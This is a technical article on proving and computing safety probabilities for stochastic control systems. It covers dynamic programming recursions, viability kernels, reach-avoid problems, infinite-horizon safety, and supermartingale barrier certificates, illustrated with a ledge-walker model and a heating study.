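When states are continuous, the recursion finds a best action separately for each of infinitely many states, and combining these choices could produce a policy so irregular that probabilities under it are undefined. The theorem therefore allows only policies that meet a regularity condition called universal measurability, and the proof shows that the best actions can always form such a policy.

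### Safe sets for a chosen level of risk

A designer often starts with a tolerated risk ε and wants to know where the process may start. Abate and colleagues define the maximal probabilistic safe set with safety level 1 − ε as the set of states from which the highest safety probability is at least 1 − ε:

S*(ε) = {x : V₀(x) ≥ 1 − ε}

This is the same idea as Doyen and De Lara's stochastic viability kernel at confidence level 1 − ε. A single run of the recursion gives the sets for all values of ε, because the designer only has to compare V₀ with a different threshold each time. In the ledge example with a horizon of four steps, they are:

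| Tolerated risk ε | Maximal probabilistic safe set |
|---|---|
| below 0.0525 | flat |
| from 0.0525 to just below 0.525 | flat, slope |
| from 0.525 to just below 1 | flat, slope, ledge |

The sets also depend on the horizon: at ε = 0.05, the slope belongs to the set for three steps but not for four.

These sets contain the allowed starting states, but the process may later leave them. At ε = 0.06, the walker may start on the slope and cross the ledge, which is outside the set, without failing. A probabilistic controlled invariant set is stricter because the process must stay inside that set with the required probability.

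### The last step before the horizon

With one step to go on the slope, "push on" and "return" have the same probability of staying safe in the table above. "Push on" leads straight to the ledge, but the ledge is in the safe set and the calculation ends at time N. A program that breaks the tie by choosing "push on" would leave the walker on the ledge then, with a 0.5 chance of falling one step later.

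Breaking ties more carefully would not always solve this. Suppose "return" led to flat with probability 0.9, to the ledge with probability 0.09 and directly to a fall with probability 0.01. With one step to go, "push on" would be strictly better, with a value of 1 compared with 0.99 for "return". With two steps to go, "return" would be far better, with a value of 0.945 compared with 0.5. A maximally safe policy can therefore choose a last action that makes a fall after the horizon much more likely, which matters if the process continues.

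One remedy is to require the last state to lie in the viability kernel. The recursion stays the same except that V_N(x) is now 1 only for states in the kernel, which in this example means only flat ground. With one step to go, "push on" then has the value 0 and "return" has the value 0.9. The stricter requirement gives lower values on the slope:

| Steps to go | Last state only has to be safe | Last state has to be in the kernel |
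|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 0.9475 | 0.945 |

A walker who ends in the kernel can stay safe forever, so each number in the right-hand column is also a lower bound on the highest probability of never falling. The middle column gives upper bounds, since a walker who never falls also stays safe for N steps. After four steps, the two bounds are 0.0025 apart.

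The remedy fails when the kernel is empty, because every value is then zero. This happens for a bounded safe set under normally distributed noise. A designer can instead require the process to end in a state from which it has a high probability of staying safe for some further period, or compute the policy for a much longer horizon than necessary and use only its early steps.

### Heating two rooms

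Abate and colleagues tested the method on a two-room version of their heating example, in which only one heater can run at a time. The goal is to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22°C for ten hours while it is 6°C outside. Each step lasts ten minutes, so the horizon is 60 steps. The temperature of room i follows this equation, where j is the other room:

next xᵢ = xᵢ + 0.022(xⱼ − xᵢ) + 0.0167(6 − xᵢ) + heat + noise

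The second term is heat exchanged between the rooms, and the third is heat lost to the outside. A running heater adds 0.8°C per step in room 1 or 0.9333°C in room 2. The noise is normally distributed with a variance of 0.06 (a standard deviation of about 0.24°C) and is independent between rooms and steps.

At 20°C, each room loses about 0.23°C per step to the outside, so between them the heaters have to run a little over half the time. A command to change the heating works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and puts the system in the wrong mode, such as heating the other room, with probability 0.1. Even a successful command takes one step to affect the temperatures.

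This delay produces states much like the ledge. If both rooms are at 17.6°C and the heating is off, the temperatures will drift down for another ten minutes whatever the controller does. With the parameters above, the chance that both rooms are still in range at the next step is about 12 percent.

The study computes the maximal probabilistic safe sets for nine safety levels from 0.5 to 0.97. The sets shrink as the required level rises. Even when the temperatures start inside the 0.97 set, there is up to a 3 percent chance under the best controller that at least one room will leave the range during the ten hours. The sets are lopsided because the cold air outside pulls the temperatures down. In simulations from random starting temperatures, most trajectories moved towards the middle of the range, and those that left the range had started near its edge.

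An ordinary thermostat waits until the temperature reaches a limit before it acts. Amin and colleagues simulated one that turned a heater on below 70°F and off above 80°F, and some of the temperatures left that range, partly because of switching delays. A maximally safe policy allows for such delays in advance because the recursion includes the chance that a command fails or takes effect too late.

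In the two-room study, the best commands hardly changed over time until the last few steps, when the end of the horizon affected them. A controller that always used the rule for time 0 would therefore have nearly the highest possible probability of staying safe, and would store only one rule instead of 60.

The same recursion works for a safe set that changes over time if round k uses the set for time k. An engineer could use this to bring a system gradually into a narrow operating range. Abate and colleagues also suggest adding a counter to the state to limit how often the heating switches, but each extra variable makes the calculation larger.

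The method's main practical limit is the size of the model. When temperatures are continuous, Vₖ has infinitely many values, so a computer can only approximate it, for example on a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per temperature, two rooms need 10,000 points for each heating mode, and six rooms need a trillion. The approximation also introduces an error, which the designer has to bound separately before treating the computed probability as a guarantee. The 2025 paper *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* uses a bound on the value function instead of its exact values, and proves safety from an upper bound on the probability of failure.

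### Reaching a target while staying safe

Many systems have to get somewhere as well as avoid danger. An aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision, and an investor may want to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the recursion to such reach-avoid problems. Let Rₖ(x) be the highest probability of reaching the target by time N without leaving the safe set first:

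- If x is in the target, Rₖ(x) = 1.
- If x is outside the safe set, Rₖ(x) = 0.
- If x is anywhere else, Rₖ(x) is the supremum over actions of E[Rₖ₊₁(next state) | x, u], or 0 if k = N.

What happens after the process reaches the target does not affect the result. If the target is the ledge, a walker on flat ground can go, push on and succeed within two steps with probability one, but then has a 0.5 chance of falling on the next step. A designer who cares about what happens afterwards should choose a target where the process can stay safely.

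In a common variant, the process must be in the target at the deadline itself. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) studies both versions in continuous time. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) points out that ordinary safety is a special case of the variant, with the whole safe set as the target. Making the viability kernel the target instead fixes the problem with the last step described above.

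Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, remove the deadline. They assume that under every Markov policy the process eventually reaches the target or an unsafe state, and that the model meets certain continuity and compactness conditions. They prove that some deterministic stationary policy is best. If flat ground is the target in the ledge example, a walker on the slope should always return, and reaches the target with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

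They also work through an example with continuous states. The state is a number x, the safe set runs from −3 to 3, and the target runs from −1 to 1. At each step, the controller can shift the state by up to 1, and standard normal noise is added. To maximise the chance of hitting the target at the next step, the controller should move the state as close to 0 as it can. From x = 2, this gives a 48 percent chance, compared with 16 percent if the controller does nothing.

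The probability of success is also the expected total reward when reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Subtracting 1 for reaching an unsafe state leaves the best policy unchanged, because the process must end in either the target or an unsafe state. Discounting the reward by a factor α per step does change the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues show that discounting is equivalent to adding a random deadline, where time runs out with probability 1 − α at each step, so the best policy may accept more danger to reach the target sooner.

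Adding a constant to every reward can do more damage, because the number of steps here depends on the policy. If the number of steps were fixed, the constant would raise every policy's total by the same amount and change nothing. Suppose the walker starts on the slope and gets 1 for reaching flat ground and −1 for falling. The best choice is to return. If we add 1 to every reward, the walker gets 2 for reaching flat ground, 0 for falling and 1 for each time step on the slope or ledge. Always returning now earns about 3.05 on average, while always pushing on earns 4. The policy with the highest reward is then to go back and forth between the slope and the ledge until the walker falls, which happens with probability one.

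## What can be guaranteed when there is no time limit?

Some systems, such as power networks, have no fixed end time, so the natural requirement is that the process never leaves the safe set over an infinite horizon. As the horizon grows, the highest safety probability can only fall or stay the same. On the slope in the ledge example, it converges to 18/19, or about 0.947.

### An equation with many solutions

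The finite-horizon recursion starts from the last step. With an infinite horizon there is no last step, but there are always equally many steps to go, so the highest safety probability V(x) no longer depends on time. In a finite model, the recursion turns into a fixed-point equation, which has V on both sides:

V(x) = I(x) × max over actions u of E[V(next state) | x, u]

Here I(x) is again 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones. In the ledge example, this gives:

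V(flat) = max{V(flat), V(slope)}

V(slope) = max{0.9 V(flat) + 0.1 V(ledge), V(ledge)}

V(ledge) = 0.5 V(slope)

The values 1, 0.947 and 0.474 for flat, slope and ledge solve these equations, and so does every non-negative multiple of them, including zero everywhere. This happens because the action "stay" reduces the first equation to V(flat) = V(flat), and nothing else in the system fixes the scale.

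Tkachev and Abate show that, for a process without a controller, the correct answer is the largest solution that never exceeds 1. The same is true of a finite model with a controller. Let f be any solution that never exceeds 1. The label function I is at least as large as f in every state. Each round of the recursion preserves this order, because raising the values of the next states cannot lower the best average. The safety probability is therefore at least f for every finite horizon, and so is its limit as the horizon grows, which is itself a solution.

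A program should therefore start from 1 on every safe state and apply the recursion repeatedly. If it starts from 0, the values stay at 0. If it starts from 0.5, they settle at 0.5, 0.474 and 0.237, exactly half the right answer. In both cases the values stop changing, so a program that only checks whether they have settled would not detect the error. The probability of failure is instead the smallest non-negative solution, so a program computing it should start from 0 on the safe states.

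Once V is known, a controller that picks any maximizing action in each state will stay safe with probability V. This holds because V also solves the equation for that policy, and the policy's own safety probability is the largest solution. Reachability problems lack this property. If the target is the ledge, "stay" and "go" both have value 1 on flat ground, but a walker who always stays never reaches the ledge.

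### When safety cannot last

An absorbing set is a set that the process, under a given policy, leaves with probability zero. The main theorem of Tkachev and Abate uses such sets to determine when lasting safety is impossible. It covers processes without a controller and makes two assumptions. The safe set must be compact, and the kernel must be weakly continuous, meaning that the expected next value of any bounded continuous function varies continuously with the present state. The following statements are then equivalent:

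- From every state, the probability of staying safe forever is zero.
- The fixed-point equation has no solution except zero.
- The safe set contains no absorbing set except the empty one.
- For some finite number of steps m, the probability of staying safe for m steps is below 1 from every state.

One direction is easy. If the safe set has an absorbing subset, a process that starts in that subset stays safe forever with probability one, so the first statement fails.

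For the other direction, suppose there is no such subset. As before, the removal algorithm for the viability kernel produces sets Rₖ, where Rₖ contains the states from which safety is certain for k steps. Under the two assumptions, every Rₖ is compact. If none were empty, they would have at least one state in common, because shrinking non-empty compact sets always do. The states common to all of them would form an absorbing set, which contradicts the supposition. So some Rₘ is empty, and no state is certain to be safe for m steps.

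Compactness and continuity also ensure that some state attains the highest m-step safety probability, ρ, so ρ is below 1. Wherever the process is after m steps, its probability of staying safe for another m steps is at most ρ. The probability of staying safe for k blocks of m steps is therefore at most ρᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

In a finite model, m is the largest number of steps in any safe state's shortest path to an unsafe state. Suppose the ledge example has no "stay" action and the walker always chooses "return" on the slope. A fall is then possible within three steps from every safe state, and the highest probability of staying safe for three steps is 0.95. The probability of still being safe after 300 steps is therefore at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

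The proof extends to processes with a controller. Tkachev and colleagues call a controlled process continuous if its set of actions is compact, the set of permitted state–action pairs is closed, and the kernel is continuous on those pairs. Under these conditions and with a compact safe set, the highest probability of staying safe forever is zero everywhere if and only if the viability kernel is empty. A best action exists at every step, and the sets Rₖ are still compact. If a state belongs to every Rₖ, the actions that lead from it to Rₖ with probability one form a compact, non-empty set for each k. These sets of actions shrink as k grows, so some action belongs to all of them and keeps the process in the intersection of the Rₖ with probability one.

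Without compactness, the theorem can fail. Suppose the state is a number, and each step multiplies it by a new draw from the standard normal distribution. Zero is absorbing, but from any other state the process has some chance of landing outside the interval from −1 to 1. If the safe set is this interval without zero, it is not closed and contains no non-empty absorbing set. Yet the state tends to shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Starting from 0.1, the process stays in the safe set forever with probability at least 0.99, by a bound of the type covered in the next section. Tkachev and Abate use examples of this kind to show that both assumptions are needed. To violate only the second assumption, they put zero back into the safe set but make the process jump from 0 to 2.

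Their analysis of the same family shows how abruptly the answer can change. It depends on the sign of the average logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value. If this average is negative, the state shrinks in the long run, and a process that starts near zero stays in the interval with probability close to one. If the average is zero or positive, the process leaves the interval with probability one from every starting point except zero. For normal draws with mean zero, the average reaches zero at a standard deviation of about 1.89.

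### Computing the probability of lasting safety

When the safe set contains an absorbing set, a finite model without a controller has a simple solution. Tkachev and Abate first find the largest absorbing subset by a graph search. They assign it the value 1, which fixes the scale, and the linear equations for the remaining states then have exactly one solution. Under the cautious policy in the ledge example, V(flat) is 1, and the equations V(slope) = 0.9 + 0.1 V(ledge) and V(ledge) = 0.5 V(slope) give V(slope) ≈ 0.947 and V(ledge) ≈ 0.474.

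This works because a trajectory that stays safe forever reaches the largest absorbing subset with probability 1, so the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that subset before leaving the safe set. The same holds for a compact safe set with continuous states if the probability of landing in each part of the safe set varies continuously with the current state. The multiplying process violates this condition because its probability of landing exactly on zero is 1 from zero and 0 from any other state.

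For such cases, Tkachev and Abate surround the absorbing set with a small region from which the process is very unlikely ever to leave the safe set. The rest of the safe set contains no absorbing set, so the process leaves that part within a predictable time and enters either the small region or the unsafe set. This reduces the infinite-horizon problem to a finite-horizon reach-avoid problem.

They test the method on a two-dimensional system whose noise is proportional to the distance from the origin, which makes the origin absorbing. The safe set is the square from −0.6 to 0.6 in each coordinate, and the small region is the square from −0.05 to 0.05. The possible error has three parts:

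- Treating the small square as perfectly safe adds at most 0.02.
- Stopping after 50 steps, when a few trajectories are still undecided, adds at most 0.112.
- Approximating the continuous states with a grid adds at most 0.1.

The total is 0.232, which is large for a probability. The calculation took 24 hours on a 2.4 GHz computer, and reducing the error with a finer grid and more steps would require more computation.

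### A small leak

An arbitrarily small error in the model can also reduce the probability of staying safe forever from a positive value to zero, as Tkachev and Abate show with a general argument. Take any process with a positive probability of staying safe forever, and suppose that at each step, with a small probability δ, the next state comes from a fixed distribution instead of the usual kernel. This distribution gives a state outside the safe set with some positive probability q. Theeffect on the transition probabilities is proportional to δ, but the chance of failure at each step is now at least δq from every state. The probability of surviving n steps is therefore at most (1 − δq)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, however small δ is.

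In the original process, the safety probability equals one in some state or comes arbitrarily close to one. The largest difference between the two answers is therefore one, the maximum possible for two probabilities.

In the ledge example, suppose that a walker on flat ground now falls with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever the action. Staying on flat ground is still the best long-run policy, and its safety probability changes as follows:

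| Steps | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

The leak makes little difference over 100 steps, but over an infinite horizon it removes the guarantee of safety. It allows a transition that was previously impossible, so the viability kernel, which used to contain flat ground, is now empty.

Experiments cannot rule out such a leak. If a walker stands on flat ground for 3,000 steps without falling, the leak is probably small, but a walker with a leak of 0.001 per step would still do this about one time in twenty. Tkachev and Abate point out that a kernel fitted only to measurements can always be altered by a negligible amount so that no absorbing set remains inside a given compact safe set. A claim of lasting safety therefore depends on knowing that certain transitions are impossible, which the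 structure of an analytical model may show. Over a finite horizon, the effect of a small error in the kernel grows with the number of steps but can be bounded, as a later section explains.

### Sets that hold the process with a given probability

In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie relax the definition of a controlled invariant set. They call a set Q an N-step probabilistic controlled invariant set at level β if, from every state in Q, some Markov policy keeps the process in Q for N steps with probability at least β. For the infinite-horizon version, some stationary policy must keep the process in Q forever with probability at least β.

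Unlike the maximal probabilistic safe sets from the previous section, which the process may leave without failing, such a set must hold the whole trajectory with the required probability. With an infinite horizon, the ledge example gives these sets:

| Required level β | Maximal probabilistic safe set | Largest probabilistic controlled invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.474 | flat, slope, ledge | flat, slope, ledge |
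| above 0.474, up to 0.9 | flat, slope | flat, slope |
| above 0.9, up to 0.947 | flat, slope | flat |
| above 0.947 | flat | flat |

The sets differ in the third row. A walker on the slope avoids a fall forever with probability 0.947, but this includes trajectories that cross the ledge and come back. The probability of never leaving the flat and the slope is only 0.9.

Under the stricter definition, a process that has stayed in Q for N steps is still in Q, so the controller can start the N-step policy again. After k repetitions, the probability of having stayed in Q is at least βᵏ. In one of the paper's examples, a room should stay between 23 and 28°C despite normally distributed disturbances. From every temperature in this range, the best policy keeps the room within it for 50 minutes with probability above 0.98. The paper reports a 0.015 chance of dropping below the lower limit, based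 on 1,000 simulated runs that started there. Running the policy 29 times in a row covers a full day and succeeds with probability at least 0.98²⁹, or about 0.56. A maximal probabilistic safe set gives no such bound, because the process may end its first N steps outside the set.

#### Why a perfectly safe core is necessary

The paper also proves that an infinite-horizon set at any positive level must contain a robust controlled invariant set, in which some policy keeps the process forever with probability one. Let the value of a state be the highest probability of staying in Q forever from that state, and let θ be the largest value. If a state has value θ, the values of its next states under the best action must average θ, with states outside Q counting as zero. No value exceeds θ, so the next state must also have value θ with probability one. Some policy therefore keeps the process among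 the states with value θ forever with probability one, so θ is one.

This argument assumes that some state attains the highest value. That is always true in a finite set but can fail in an infinite one, such as the interval without zero. When each step multiplies the state by a standard normal draw, the process stays in this set forever with probability at least 0.48 from every starting point, but the set has no perfectly safe core.

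A bounded safe set also has no such core when there is normal noise in every direction. For its infinite-horizon example, the paper truncates the normal distribution at a fixed size. It then computes the robust set and adds every state from which some action leads into that set with probability at least 0.8. The result is an infinite-horizon set at level 0.8, though not necessarily the largest one. In the ledge example, this shortcut gives flat and slope for any level up to 0.9 but never includes the ledge, because no action leads from there directly to flat ground.

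#### Linear and mixed-integer programmes

The paper's algorithm finds the largest probabilistic controlled invariant set in a finite model. It starts with Q equal to the safe set, computes the highest probability of staying in Q from each state, removes the states where this is below β, and repeats with the smaller set. In the ledge example with β = 0.93, it first removes the ledge. This lowers the slope's highest probability of staying in Q from 0.947 to 0.9, so it removes the slope in the next round.

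For a finite horizon, each round solves a linear programme, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

minimise Σₖ Σₓ vₖ(x)

subject to vₖ(x) ≥ Σ_y P(y | x, u) vₖ₊₁(y) for every x in Q, action u and time k below N,

and v_N(x) ≥ 1 for every x in Q

The second sum in the objective and the sum over y both run over the states in Q. The constraints keep each vₖ(x) at or above the best achievable probability, and minimising the objective lowers it to exactly that value.

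With an infinite horizon, the same minimisation would return zero, because zero solves the fixed-point equation. The paper therefore maximises the sum of the values, limits each value to at most 1, and requires it to equal the best average that any action achieves. This last requirement needs a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, to mark an action that attains the maximum. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which can be very slow to solve for large models.

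A finite model does not need the yes-or-no variables. Under any policy, a process that stays in Q forever reaches the viability kernel of Q with probability one. We can therefore find the kernel by removing states, set its value to 1, and use an ordinary linear programme to compute the highest probability of reaching it. In the ledge example, this means minimising V(slope) + V(ledge) subject to V(slope) ≥ 0.9 + 0.1 V(ledge), V(slope) ≥ V(ledge) and V(ledge) ≥ 0.5 V(slope), which again gives 0.947 for the slope and 0.474 for the ledge.

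The paper tests its infinite-horizon algorithm on a robot in a four-by-four grid with obstacles. The robot can face four directions, so the model has 64 states. The robot has four actions. When it drives forward, it goes straight with probability 0.8 and drifts left or right with probability 0.1 each. Turning right and then driving works with probability 0.95; otherwise the robot either fails to turn or turns 180 degrees. One cell is absorbing, so a robot that enters it never collides with anything afterwards.

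The algorithm needs only two rounds to find the largest set from which the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 0.9. In one simulated run of 30 steps, the robot reached the absorbing cell without a collision. The 0.9 guarantee is possible because the robot stays safe forever once it enters that cell. If it had to keep moving and had some risk of drifting into an obstacle from every part of the grid, no set would qualify at any positive probability.

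### How quickly safety runs out

When every policy has zero probability of keeping the system safe forever, that probability cannot help a designer choose between policies. But one policy might keep the system safe for an hour and another for a century. The designer can compare them by how quickly the probability of remaining safe falls over time.

Fix a policy in a finite model, and let M be the table of transition probabilities between safe states only. If the starting distribution is μ, the probability of staying safe for n steps is μMⁿ𝟏, where 𝟏 is a column of ones. Suppose that the process can get from any safe state to any other without failing and does not move between them in a fixed cycle. For large n, the safety probability is then close to a constant times Λⁿ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. This is the largest number for which some positive function e solves:

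Λ e(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) e(y), with the sum over safe states y

When Λ = 1, this is the fixed-point equation for the policy. If that equation has no positive solution, the eigenvalue measures how much the values must shrink at each step.

For example, suppose a walker on patrol tosses a coin between "stay" and "go" on flat ground and always returns from the slope. The walker will eventually fall with probability one. The patrol's leading eigenvalue is about 0.983, so in the long run a walker who hasn't yet fallen has about a 1.7 percent chance of falling at each step.

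The 1.7 percent comes from the long-run distribution of walkers who have not fallen. In a large group of such walkers, this distribution settles at 62.9 percent on flat ground, 33.7 percent on the slope and 3.4 percent on the ledge. It is called the quasi-stationary distribution because it then stays the same from step to step among those who have not fallen. Half of the walkers on the ledge fall at the next step, which is 1.7 percent of all those still walking.

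Another measure is the mean time to failure. From any safe state, it equals one step plus the average of the mean time from the next state. For the patrol, it is 60 steps from flat ground, 58 from the slope and 30 from the ledge. If the starting state is drawn from the quasi-stationary distribution, it is 1/(1 − Λ), or about 58 steps.

The mean time to failure can make a system look safer than it is. With the leak of 0.001, the mean on flat ground is 1,000 steps, but only 37 percent of walkers last that long. In the original ledge example, the cautious walker's mean time to failure from the slope is infinite because most walkers never fall, but about one in nineteen does.

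The decay rate has the opposite weakness, since it ignores early risks. Suppose a walker in a shelter faces a 1 percent risk of failure per step. A better shelter has a risk of only 0.1 percent per step, but the single step needed to get there carries a 50 percent risk of failure. A policy that optimises the decay rate will make the crossing, because the better shelter gives a higher chance of survival in the long run. For any horizon of up to 76 steps, though, staying put is safer.

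### Adding an emergency control

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* uses the decay rate as a learning objective. It defines the safety exponent as λ = log Λ, which is zero when the safety probability does not decay and more negative the faster it decays. Two controls act at every step. The regular control u is chosen to keep the average running cost low, and the emergency control v is chosen to maximise the safety exponent.

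A single controller could choose both actions, but the authors separate them so that safety does not depend on the regular control behaving well. They evaluate each emergency action against the worst regular action, which leads to this version of the eigenvalue equation:

Λ e(x) = max over v of min over u of Σ_y P(y | x, u, v) e(y), with the sum over safe states y

The regular control then has to minimise its cost without undermining safety. To ensure this, the paper replaces the transition probabilities with those of a process that has survived for a very long time. For a fixed pair of policies, the new probability of moving from x to y is P(y | x) e(y) / (Λ e(x)), which favours next states with better long-term survival. In the patrol example, the chance of slipping from the slope to the ledge drops from 10 percent to about 5.2 percent, and the chance of falling from the ledge drops to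 zero. The average cost therefore covers only walkers who survive, and it leaves out the cost of failures if the true process can still fail.

The algorithm learns from observed transitions without knowing their probabilities. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts the estimate after every step. The estimates for the emergency control change quickly, while those for the regular control change slowly enough that the emergency control can be treated as almost fixed.

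The emergency estimates provably converge with probability one under several assumptions. Under every pair of policies, the process must be able to get from any safe state to any other, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. Every combination of actions must leave some chance that the next state is safe, and the algorithm must keep trying every combination in every safe state. The ledge example fails the first condition because a walker who always stays on flat ground never visits the slope.

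If some emergency policy can keep the next state safe with certainty, from every safe state and whatever the regular action, then the policy obtained in the limit of training stays safe forever with probability one. This condition requires the whole safe set to be controlled invariant, so a single state like the ledge violates it. The guarantee does not cover exploration during training or any policy produced by a finite amount of training.

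## How can a safety bound be proved without computing the exact probability?

The recursions in the previous two sections compute a value for every state, and a computer cannot store that many once a model has more than a few continuous variables. A designer who only needs to prove that the probability of failure is below some limit can instead find one function of the state that passes a few tests. Researchers call such a function a supermartingale certificate or a barrier certificate. Anyone can check it without knowing how it was found.

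### The certificate theorem

Fix a policy, and let h be a function that gives each state a number. Suppose that h passes three tests:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- h(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- E[h(next state) | x] ≤ h(x) + c in every safe state, for some constant c ≥ 0.

The probability of failure within N steps is then at most h(x₀) + cN, where x₀ is the starting state. If c = 0, the probability of ever failing is at most h(x₀).

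We can think of h as a danger score. The process can fail only if its score reaches 1 or more. If the score starts low and hardly rises on average, the process is unlikely to fail.

In the ledge example, take the cautious policy, under which the walker stays on flat ground and returns from the slope. These scores pass all three tests with c = 0:

| State | h | Average h after one step |
|---|---|---|
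| Flat | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 0.06 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 |
| Ledge | 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.53 |
| Fallen | 1 | no test needed |

A walker who starts on the slope therefore has at most a 6 percent chance of ever falling. The exact probability is 1/19, about 5.3 percent. The scores for the slope and the ledge are slightly higher than the exact failure probabilities, so the inequalities have some slack. The same table would still prove the 6 percent bound if "return" slipped onto the ledge with probability 0.109 instead of 0.1.

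If we add the leak from the previous section, a walker on flat ground falls with probability 0.001 at each step. The average score after a step from flat ground is then 0.001, so the third test needs c = 0.001. Starting on flat ground, the bound over 100 steps is 10 percent, and the exact probability is 9.5 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 100 percent and is useless, while the exact probability is 63 percent.

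The theorem also applies to continuous states, and it gives the previous section's bound for the process that multiplies its state by a standard normal draw at each step. The function h(x) = x² is at least 1 outside the interval from −1 to 1, and its average after one step from x is exactly x². A process that starts at 0.1 therefore leaves the interval with probability at most h(0.1) = 0.01.

### Why the bound holds

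The proof uses an inequality associated with the mathematicians Jean Ville and Joseph Doob. A supermartingale is a random sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … whose average next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. For a supermartingale that is never negative and any positive number λ, the inequality is:

P(Mₜ ≥ λ for some t) ≤ M₀ / λ

Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games, and cannot go into debt. By the inequality, the chance of ever holding £100 or more is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching that amount and end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible when no game is favourable.

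To apply this to safety, stop the process at the first unsafe state it reaches, and define Mₜ = h(xₜ) + c(N − t) for t ≤ N, which is never negative. While the process is in a safe state, the average of h rises by at most c per step and the second term falls by c, so the average of M does not rise. After the process stops, h stays the same and the second term keeps falling. If the process reaches an unsafe state by time N, h is at least 1 at that time, and so is M. By the inequality with λ = 1, the probability of reaching an unsafe state by time N is at most M₀ = h(x₀) + cN. When c = 0, the sequence does not depend on N, so the bound holds for all time.

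### From stochastic stability to barrier certificates

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) traces this type of bound to chapter 3 of Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. Kushner worked out many examples but gave no general algorithm for finding a good function h. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) provided one for continuous-time systems, and *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presented the method in a journal article.

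The name comes from Prajna's work on systems without chance. There, a barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set. Under unbounded noise, almost no system could meet this requirement, so Prajna required the function to be a supermartingale and used it to bound the probability of reaching the unsafe region. For a system dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dW, where W is Brownian motion, the third test becomes:

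∇h(x) · f(x) + ½ Tr(g(x)ᵀ ∇²h(x) g(x)) ≤ 0

The first term is the change in h caused by the drift. The second is the average change caused by the noise, which depends on how h curves. In Prajna's version, the process also stops when it leaves the region the model covers, so the bound excludes failures after that point.

Prajna's method uses c = 0, which excludes many practical systems. As shown earlier, a process with normal noise in every direction eventually leaves any bounded safe set, so a certificate with c = 0 would have to be at least 1 everywhere. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) also notes that such certificates require a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point.

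Allowing h to rise a little solves this problem for finite horizons. In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (journal version 2012), Steinhardt and Tedrake call such a function a c-martingale, where c is the permitted rise at each step and can vary with time. The bound is then h(x₀) plus the sum of the permitted rises. In one example, a controller keeps a pendulum balanced upright for an hour, with 100 steps per second and normal noise at every step. They want to bound the probability that the pendulum tilts by more than 30 degrees.

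Their function is the exponential of a quadratic, minus 1. It is zero when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and with the paper's constants it is at least about 30 million once the tilt reaches 30 degrees. Its average rises by less than 0.03 per step, so it rises by less than about 11,000 over the 360,000 steps. Dividing 11,000 by 30 million gives a failure probability of less than 0.0004. A polynomial grows more slowly towards the edge and would give a weaker bound.

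The bound h(x₀) + cN grows in a straight line, but the chance of survival under a constant risk decays exponentially. Steinhardt and Tedrake credit Kushner with a version that has the right shape. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it replaces the third test with a slightly stricter one:

E[h(next state) | x] ≤ (1 − c) h(x) + c

The probability of failure within N steps is then at most 1 − (1 − c)ᴺ(1 − h(x₀)). The scores for the ledge example with the leak also satisfy this condition, again with c = 0.001. Starting from flat ground, the bound is now 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is the exact failure probability for every N.

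### A certificate is a relaxed Bellman equation

The fixed-point equation from the previous section is a Bellman equation. A certificate with c = 0 satisfies the corresponding equation for the probability of failure, with "equals" replaced by "is at least".

The theorem also has a proof that needs no result about supermartingales. At the horizon, h is at least as large as the exact probability of failure in every state. Each step of the dynamic programming recursion preserves this inequality, as in the previous section, because in safe states h is at least its own average over the next state. When c is positive, the same argument works for h plus c times the number of steps left. Chen and colleagues prove the general version this way, and the proof shows that a certificate is an upper bound on the dynamic programming solution at every stage.

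The exact probability of ever failing satisfies all the certificate conditions, and no certificate with c = 0 can be smaller. Xue (2024) uses this in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* to prove that, for a process with a fixed policy, a certificate that proves P(ever failing) ≤ ε exists if and only if the bound is true. If a search finds no certificate for a true bound, one still exists, and the search may have covered the wrong functions.

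In a finite model, a linear programme finds the smallest certificate. For the cautious walker, it is:

minimise h(flat) + h(slope) + h(ledge)

subject to h(slope) ≥ 0.9 h(flat) + 0.1 h(ledge),

h(ledge) ≥ 0.5 h(slope) + 0.5,

and h ≥ 0 in every state

The solution is 0, 0.053 and 0.526, the exact probabilities of failure.

When the policy has not been chosen, the bound holds for all policies if every action passes the third test in every safe state. This condition is a list of linear inequalities. If at least one action passes in each safe state, the bound holds for a policy that picks those actions. A linear programme cannot express this weaker condition directly, because it involves a choice between inequalities.

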